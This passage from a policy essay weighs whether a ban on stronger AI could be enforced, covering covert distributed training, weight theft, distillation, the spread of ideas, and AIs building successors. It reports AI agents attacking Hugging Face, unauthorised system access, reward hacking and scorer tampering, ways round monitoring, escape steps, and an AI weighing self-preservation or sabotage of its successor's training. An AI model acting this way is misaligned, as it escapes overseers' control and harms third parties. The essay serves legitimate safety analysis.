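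Rahman estimates that this would cut the largest model one unregistered site can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A builder would need about five times as many sites to make an equally good model, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published seven weeks before the full paper, says the change nearly doubles the cost. The limit would make no difference at either end of the table, where the cheapest sites already consist of 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory. Two such sites would still be enough to break the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

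Other countermeasures depend on the number of sites. A builder with hundreds of sites needs many more staff, any of whom might talk. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states. Buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips also leaves a financial trail, and auditors could look for purchases split up to avoid notice, as they do when checking for money laundering. Inspectors who find one site may find evidence of the rest, but they would have to visit the suspected sites at the same time because some newer methods let training continue when part of the network disappears.

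Rahman also favours a register of chips whose location can be verified. A chip would answer coded messages from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be, since no signal travels faster than light. Most chips already in use can't do this. Monitoring internet traffic looks much less promising. The sites would exchange under 40 megabits per second, less than an average American home connection can carry, and could encrypt the traffic and vary its timing.

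### The largest run so far

The largest publicly known run of this kind completed by late 2026 appears to be the one that trained Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, about 20 participants trained it over the internet on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens, each using eight Nvidia B200 chips. Clark compares the result to an ordinary model of 2023 or 2024. Rahman puts the run at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's limit and a two-thousandth of the estimate for a frontier run. Eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, so each participant would have had to register under the draft.

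Other projects have been smaller or have stopped early. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes splitting a model of 100 billion weights among single A100 chips in five American data centres. The network reached about 65 per cent of the speed expected from chips in one place, but the team ended the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world to train a model of only 7.5 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections at least 20 times as fast as Rahman assumes. These results show what the method can do over slow connections, but they show very little about how long a network of secret sites would stay hidden, because all of these teams publicised their work.

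## What can be copied and what cannot

The number of capable builders also depends on how much they can copy rather than make themselves. A finished model costs almost nothing to copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The owner keeps the original and may not know that a copy exists. Nobody can copy the model's training chips this way.

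| Input or product | What it takes to get another | Whether a government can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and data | A file transfer | Only if it knows where every copy is |
| Ideas | A conversation or a paper | No |
| Skilled people | Years of training and experience | It can forbid their work, but they still know how to do it |
| Chips | About $30,000 each, from a few factories | Yes, if it can find them |
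| Power plants and chip factories | Years of construction | Yes |

Nuclear weapons depend much more than AI models do on things that nobody can copy. Each bomb needs new plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a thief who steals a design still has to obtain the material, and a thief who steals a bomb has only one bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Chips also restrain builders less than uranium does in one respect, because an explosion uses up the uranium, whereas chips used to run one model can later help train another.

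### Copying before a success and after it

Copying helps builders even before anyone has succeeded in building a banned successor. A group that downloads a strong model and reads the published methods only has to work out the remaining steps. This increases both the number of capable builders and each one's chance of success.

After someone has built a successor, copying its weights can spread it to many holders and make the success permanent. If only one project has them, enforcers who find it can seize the machines and erase the files. People would still know that such a system is possible, and some would remember how they built it, but another builder would have to repeat much of the work. If copies exist in places enforcers don't know about, erasing the original achieves little.

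The pessimistic argument depends on this later copying only in certain cases. A builder who keeps the weights secure remains the only holder. Others get them only if someone steals them, the builder shares or sells them, or the system spreads itself. If a successor is so powerful that its first use decides everything, the disaster is final even without a second copy. Later copying therefore matters most when a successor is dangerous but governments could still shut it down if they knew where every copy was.

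### Published models

Some developers publish their models' weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why this is irreversible. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and share copies that run where nobody can monitor them.

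Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that published models had trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

That lag measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, which, as scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out, is different from how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5's 150 points to GPT-5.5's 158.2, so a follower advancing at that pace would need about eight months to gain 8 points, and one with fewer chips might need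 longer.

The measured lag also depends on the test. On an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a private model from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If that applies to Epoch AI's figure, the true lag could be nearly eight months. However, the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for them may run the models badly.

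AISI measured how far open models lag behind private ones in hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best private models released four months before it. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps that the private models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

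By October the top open model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. A model that far behind can still do damage. Some security fixes for the Firefox browser were public but had not yet reached users, and GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

No open model in these comparisons has overtaken the leading private models overall. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did beat them on one narrow test, a leaderboard for programming websites, and came third on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that it appeared ten weeks after Dario Amodei had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Kimi K3 rivalled the leaders on other benchmarks,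 so its release does little to contradict his estimate. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

Everyone who downloads an open model starts from the same level, some months behind the leaders. Without a ban, the leaders keep moving ahead. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best private models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks. Once a ban stops the leaders, keeping the best weights private delays a covert builder only by the time it takes to close the gap, and enforcers gain no more time than that.

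### Training on another model's answers

Even if a company keeps its model's weights private, customers can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation.

According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ThePrint reports that later that year Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

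American security agencies backed the accusation in a September advisory. According to the advisory, quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and cuts their costs. China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said the United States had extensively distilled Chinese models. The developers reported the number of exchanges, which doesn't show how much the other company's model improved. The developers also compete with the companies they accuse.

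Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate the benefit. DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on the answers of its reasoning model, R1, which uses 37 billion weights at each step. On a benchmark of competition-style mathematics, R1 scored 97.3 per cent, a student model with 32 billion weights scored 94.3, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent and the two students scored 62.1 and 33.8. The smallest student kept most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half of its score in science, so a builder who judged it by mathematics alone would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability had been copied.

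Distillation needs very little data. Developers can distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach nearly the same level across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow the gap for the companies it considers but probably not close it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined. If a company had a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation cut the amount it needed by a factor of four, it would still be at a disadvantage of 2.5 to one.

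Epoch AI describes no case in which distillation put a follower ahead. Reasoning well across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error, which a follower has to do for itself. Even the evidence that distillation helps followers catch up is disputed. The Interconnects article on Kimi K3 argues that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to that model, and credits Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training tasks.

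Developers can limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts or keeping their strongest models to themselves. But *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes a method that is harder to block, in which the copier buys other people's conversations with the model. If a ban let companies keep selling access to existing models, covert builders could use the same methods to come close to matching the best model on sale.

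### Stolen weights

Theft could let a follower catch up with the leader overnight, because the thief gets the whole model, possibly before its owner has released it. In 2024, the RAND Corporation defined five levels of security for model weights, based on which attackers each would probably stop. The first level stops amateurs, and the third stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the fifth would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

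Scher judges that company security is unlikely to hold against well-resourced states, and people inside the companies seem to agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez in September 2025 that security staff at leading companies assume the Chinese government has probably already got into their systems. In his paraphrase, "if they really wanted something, they could take it". This account is second-hand, and it isn't evidence that a state has taken anything.

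Little is publicly known about actual losses. The clearest early case is the leak of Meta's first Llama model. In early 2023, Meta gave the model's weights to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Developers soon built many variants, but none overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same month as the leak. Llama was well behind the frontier when it leaked, so the case shows how fast weights spread but is weak evidence of what a rival could do with the best model.

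A state that stole the best model would still need chips to run it and improve on it, so in an open race a leader with more chips would probably regain its lead. Under a ban the leader would have stopped, so the thief could take its time improving the model. Protecting weights therefore becomes more important once a ban begins, although a company that can no longer build successors may have less money and less reason to pay for that protection.

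### Ideas that move with staff and papers

Scher notes that many algorithmic secrets are small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. Researchers take them to new jobs, discuss them with friends, or work them out from what a company has published.

Epoch AI reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. It also reports that several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Followers had taken much longer to match an earlier frontier model, GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open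 model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, matched it.

Copying ideas gives companies that are behind only limited help in catching up, because large companies also read small companies' papers and hire their staff. A follower who understands a new method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader moves on in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so evidently they still have to find out for themselves what works, despite copying.

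Still, copied ideas have helped followers overtake leaders. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models, which were ahead of Google's by the early 2020s. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, taking years of experience with them. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index that yaroslavvb used. Both companies also made discoveries of their own and raised enough money to buy compute on a scale similar to their rivals'. Their success fits Epoch AI's conclusion that compute has the largest influence on who can compete at the frontier.

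Under a ban, a covert builder could catch up to today's methods by copying ideas, but it would still need chips to go further.

### When the researchers are software

The supply of skilled people has so far limited the number of projects. An AI system that could do their work would be a file, and anyone with the file could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

By a rough estimate, 1,000 H100 chips could run the equivalent of 10,000 copies. Suppose the system uses 100 billion weights at each step and so needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An H100 working at a tenth of its peak speed performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is enough to produce 500 tokens per second. If each copy works at 50 tokens per second, one chip supports the equivalent of ten copies. The total of 10,000 is twice the roughly 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues count at the leading companies, and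 the copies could run around the clock. Real systems would need extra capacity to store the context of long tasks, so the true number could be several times lower.

These copies would not make the project as productive as 10,000 human experts. They would all have the same weights, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about power when he counts a million copies of one AI as a single mind. In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Claude usually did worse than the researcher when the researcher had chosen well. More copies of a system with poor judgement would produce more proposals but would not necessarily choose better ones.

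Copied researchers would also run short of chips to test their ideas on. Most compute spending at AI companies already goes to experiments, and a covert project would have to divide its chips between running its researchers, testing their ideas and training the successor. Even if all 1,000 chips did nothing but train, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 79 years. The researchers could shorten this by finding more efficient methods, but they would have to test each method on the same chips. The supply of chips would replace the scarcity of experts as the limit on the number of builders.

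This would favour whoever had the most chips before a ban. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best AI to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Scher suggests two ways to keep such researchers away from covert builders. The first is to prevent developers from making them, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research. Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, so a model with a low score might still be able to do AI research. The second is to stop the weights of capable systems from spreading, through better security and rules against publishing them.

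Neither measure would help once the weights of a capable AI researcher were public, which might happen soon after the first such system appeared. At the lags reported in 2026, a comparable open model would follow in roughly four to eight months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for home computers matched the frontier's benchmark scores within a year. Small models often do worse on broad work than on benchmarks, so they might take longer to catch up in research. A ban on training could prevent developers from making the smaller version. But if they had already published it, a later ban could restrict the chips that run it without making expert labour scarce again.

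## Whether an AI could build its successor without permission

If AI can do a researcher's work, an AI could also build its own successor. A ban written for companies and states would then have to stop software that its own makers may not fully control. How hard this would be depends on where the AI works and whether anyone has told it to build a successor.

| Where the AI works | What it already has | What it lacks | Who has to stop it |
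|---|---|---|---|
| On its developer's computers, at the developer's direction | Chips, code, data, weights and expert help | Some of the judgement of a good researcher | The developer's managers, or a government with power over them |
| On its developer's computers, without permission | The same inputs, if it can reach them | A way to use many chips unnoticed | The developer's security staff |
| Outside its developer's computers | Its skills and perhaps a copy of its own weights | Chips, money and a legal identity | Cloud companies, banks and governments wherever it finds chips |

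### When the developer directs the work

Companies already use AI to help build its successors, as Anthropic does with Claude. Managers can stop this work by ordering a halt, without anyone having to search for hidden chips. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each ordered several halts, all of them partial.

Much of a model's later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts practice tasks and earns rewards for success. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. In April the company froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of those in use. Over the summer it discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. It then paused the riskier reinforcement learning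 for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

OpenAI ordered its first training halt after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training of its strongest models for two weeks. It held back one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again. That halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

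*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a newsletter commentary on the summer's events, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused only the parts of their work that they couldn't trust. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August and moved many of Astra's chips to other models. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, according to dates from METR's study in The Indian Express. Anthropic's summer pause may have slowed its training of new models but did not stop it.

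The delay Amodei announced on 30 November affects a whole model, because it moves the start of the main training stage from November to January. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January. But he still intends to build the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

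*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for training or will see when it begins. In a stock-market filing on 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes the company did move something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so customers were still getting newer products despite the delay.

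Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

At present such a wait would slow research only slightly, because staff can keep using the previous model. Anthropic's staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, and about six times as productive with an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5. If those factors apply to 55 per cent of the work, as in the earlier illustration of Amdahl's law, research as a whole goes about 2.02 times as fast with the new model and 1.85 times as fast with the old. Fourteen days with the old model would set research back by a little over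 one day, and 90 days would set it back by about eight. The setback would be far larger if the new model could do nearly all the research by itself and the old one couldn't. The wait also gives people time to test a model before it helps shape the next one.

These halts show that a developer can quickly stop its most advanced training when it wants to, but may soon resume it. OpenAI's two general halts lasted 25 days in total. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither company was stopping development. A halt at one company doesn't bind its rivals, so preventing directed AI research from producing a successor anywhere would require every capable developer to stop, or governments to make them stop.

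### What an AI can do by itself

An AI working without permission can't rely on its developer's staff to correct its mistakes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested how well agents manage without that help. The study gave research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

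Two failures are weak evidence of the failure rate, since a system that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But they are consistent with Anthropic's own test of research judgement, and an AI that can write and run any experiment may still waste computing power on the wrong ones.

In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, because its own main measurement did not give a reliable result. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some of the tasks. When METR discarded those attempts, it estimated a horizon of 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five working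 years). Because the interval was so wide, METR did not treat the estimate as robust.

By November, METR had found that people at Anthropic still controlled the research and that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant. It also found "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". METR added that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain because much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

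An AI working outside its developer's computers would also need to be able to obtain money and computing power, copy its weights to another machine, start the copy and keep it running. AISI tests models on simplified versions of these tasks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

If a complete escape took five such steps, and each succeeded independently 5 per cent of the time, all five would succeed about once in three million attempts. At 60 per cent per step, they would succeed about once in 13. These combined odds make the rise look more alarming than the separate scores do, but AISI ran its tests in controlled settings, and an AI attempting a real escape would face defenders and unfamiliar obstacles. Even an AI that did everything in the tests would only have copied itself, which might be a step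 towards building a successor but isn't the same as building one.

### Unauthorised work on the developer's computers

A large company that develops an AI already has everything the AI would need to build its successor. If the AI used these resources without permission, outside enforcers would have trouble noticing, because they would see a known data centre using its usual amount of electricity. They would depend on the developer to notice what its own systems were doing.

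The attack on Hugging Face shows how long a developer can take to discover what its own agents have done. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability, and a later investigation by METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

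METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The reported events did not include training a model. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's view that the incident caused little tangible damage but that more capable systems behaving the same way could cause far more.

An AI might be able to complete a modest training run in nine days. If it diverted 1 per cent of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, it would have the equivalent of 11,900 H100s. At 40 per cent efficiency, these would perform about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in nine days, more than three times the MIRI draft's limit on training runs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same chips almost seven years. To match a frontier run within months, the AI would have to take a large share of Anthropic's chips, and researchers waiting to use them would probably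 notice.

The Hugging Face incident was not the only one. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California has sued the company and counts 80 incidents that it says showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These figures cover many kinds of behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often an AI would try to build a successor.

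Even very rare behaviour matters when a company runs so many agents. Suppose each of the roughly 30,000 agents active on Anthropic's main internal platform starts one new task a day, or about 11 million tasks a year in total. If one task in a million led to an attempt at unauthorised training, the company would have to stop about 11 attempts a year on average. The average would be the same if attempts came in clusters, as they might when many copies of one model face the same situation.

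Developers have added defences since July. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI can then stop a model's further output on its research systems within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

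The slow part is noticing that something is wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

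An AI might also influence its successor without diverting any chips. If it helps to write the code and practice tasks for an authorised training run, it could alter them so that the next model acquires goals or habits that nobody approved. The company would get the stronger model it had planned, but the AI would have designed part of it. Security staff looking for stolen computing power would not detect this, because none would be missing.

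No published case shows an AI deliberately building its successor without permission, but accidental faults have made it into the training of new models. Anthropic found that it had mistakenly trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this can teach a model to hide how it reached a decision. In some cases, its automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks and human reviewers dismissed the warnings. A deliberate change might be harder to find, because the AI could try to make it look harmless.

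Independent inspectors are beginning to look for such problems. METR plans to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect them doing so. A ban on training stronger models would close this route, because there would be no authorised run for an AI to alter.

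### An AI outside its developer's control

The strongest objection to the idea that an escaped AI could build a successor is that it would have to find its own chips. The table shows what a frontier training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP and two smaller runs would cost at an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour.

| Training compute | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | Cost of renting them |
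|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $14 million |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | $140,000 |

Anyone renting 290,000 chips would be one of the largest customers in the world, and a cloud company would want to know who was paying, but a customer renting 29 would attract no attention. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how small a training run could produce a successor.

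An escaped AI with a copy of its own weights might not need a full frontier training run to build a successor. It could skip the main training stage and try to improve the copy with reinforcement learning, or write better software for the copy to use. But developers also start from strong models when they do this work, and they still use a lot of compute. The run that OpenAI held back until 28 August, for example, was a large reinforcement learning run. Nobody has shown publicly that a few dozen chips, or even a few thousand, could substantially improve the strongest existing model.

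The AI could also wait until training a successor took fewer chips. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a run that needs 290,000 chips today would need about 2,900 in a little over four years. The AI would have to stay hidden until then, and with a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice each month, it would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 months. Copies in many places would improve its odds, because enforcers would have to find every one. If other developers were free to continue while it waited, they would probably build something stronger, and it would no longer be close to the frontier.

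An AI that stole computing power would avoid paying rent for it. But if it took over many small machines, it would lose most of the extra compute as its network grew, as the builder did in Rahman's simulation. The owner of each machine it took over might also notice.

An escaped AI would in some ways be harder to stop than a group of people. It wouldn't need a large staff, so there may be nobody to inform on it, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter it. But it would be easier to stop in one respect, because it couldn't build a data centre or a chip factory without people or robots to do the physical work. It would have to rent machines, break into them, or get people to help, knowingly or not.

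No single authority could prevent all of this. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were, banks would have to block the money, and owners of infected machines would have to disconnect them. The original developer could help by telling others how to recognise the model's activity. If copies were running in several countries, governments would have to quickly share what they knew. Amodei welcomes an American plan for a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help with this, but each government would still have to act on machines in its own territory. Cutting power or internet access across whole regions to reach the last copies would do enormous harm to the people there.

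Controls on chips would work against an AI as they do against people. A registered chip in an inspected building is no easier for an AI to use secretly than for a company, and a chip that needs regular permission to keep working would stop for either of them without it. The possibility of an AI escaping is therefore a weak argument against chip controls. It is a stronger argument against a ban that relies only on developers' promises, because the AI would not have made any.

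### Whether an AI would have a reason to build one

An AI able to build its successor without permission won't do so unless something leads it to try. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Here, "want" means only that an AI acts consistently to bring something about.

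Salib argues that an AI would have the same reason as people to fear building a system more capable than itself. The new system's goals might conflict with its builder's, and the builder might then be unable to stop it. Unless the AI knew how to pass its own goals on to its successor, it could be creating a rival that would replace it. People don't know how to give an AI their goals reliably, and an AI might not know how to do so either. Salib expects an AI that can improve itself to be able to see this danger.

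This reasoning is weak when a developer directs the work. The company wants the successor built, so the model needs no motive of its own, and a model trained to follow instructions may build it regardless of what it will be like. Only an AI that cared about its own future goals and was willing to disobey to protect them would refuse.

The argument also assumes that the AI thinks about the long term, but Anthropic's research suggests that systems can go wrong in another way. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks in which cheating could earn rewards. In later simulations, the model attacked other systems and tampered with the process that scored it. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. A system that pursues a high score in this way might train a stronger model if that helped with the task, without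 considering what the stronger model would do afterwards.

An AI that does plan ahead might find it easier than people do to give a successor its goals. It could start from a copy of its own weights, make a small change, test the result and discard it if the goals seemed to have shifted. But if each change had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goals, 50 changes in a row would preserve them only about 60 per cent of the time. An AI that knew this might stop early, which would support Salib's conclusion more for large improvements than for small ones.

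A cautious AI might still risk building a successor if the alternative were worse. Developers replace their models every few months, so the AI would probably be replaced even if it built nothing. Suppose it saw a 10 per cent chance that its developer's next model would share its goals, and a 40 per cent chance that one it built itself would. Building a successor would then be the better gamble, even though that successor probably wouldn't share its goals. A lasting ban on stronger models would change this calculation, because the AI would no longer expect its developer to replace it with one.

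The same fear could lead an AI to interfere with the successors that people build. An AI that considered the next model a threat might do poor work on it, or alter its training to try to pass on its own goals. Salib's argument is therefore some reason to expect fewer secret projects by AIs, but also a reason to trust AIs less when they help with authorised ones.

How much protection this reluctance offers depends on how similar the AIs are. If one copy of a model is reluctant to build a successor, most other copies probably are too, though copies can still behave differently, as in the Hugging Face incident, where roughly three in five agents joined the attack. Reluctance in one company's model is only weak evidence of reluctance in another company's, because the two models may have learned different goals.

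## What earlier bans show about single violations

Governments and professional bodies have banned other things that one violator could do in secret. The closest comparisons to a ban on stronger AI are the bans on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the industrial gas CFC-11 and heritable gene editing (changing an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit). Someone has broken or evaded each of these bans, but none of them collapsed afterwards.

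### How far nuclear weapons spread

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. According to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*, there were nine at the start of 2026.

Kennedy assumed in his forecast that talks on banning nuclear tests would fail. The talks partly succeeded, and in 1968 governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. It lets five countries keep their weapons and commits every other member never to acquire any. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) describes the old fear that nuclear power would spread nuclear weapons as partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because worried governments adopted policies that made it less likely to come true. Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong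 for the same reason, so its failure doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one (16 according to a second published summary of the paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa is the only one of the ten to have dismantled its whole arsenal (Our World in Data, *Nuclear Weapons*).

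Almost half of the countries that considered nuclear weapons never started a programme, but about six in ten of those that started one succeeded. The success rate may be higher for countries set on having a bomb, because Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which draws on the same dataset, also counts programmes that aim only at being able to build weapons at short notice. Restraint has evidently worked best before a programme begins, and the companies that train frontier AI models began theirs long ago.

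The treaty's members have a better record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that seven members pursued nuclear weapons and that none is known to have acquired any while still a member. North Korea, one of the seven, built them after leaving. Seven cases are too few to support much confidence, because even if each programme had a 35 per cent chance of success, all seven would fail about 5 per cent of the time.

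### How long secret programmes lasted

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its main nuclear research site, Tuwaitha, twice a year. They inspected little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme there and elsewhere. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost between 5 and 10 billion dollars.

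The programme relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to separate the two main kinds of uranium atom. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, so intelligence agencies and independent experts overlooked it. Iraq started from published American data and ordered the iron cores for its magnets in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion. It also considered another method, gaseous diffusion, but rejected it partly because buying the equipment might attract attention, so scrutiny of that method helped push Iraq towards one that nobody was watching.

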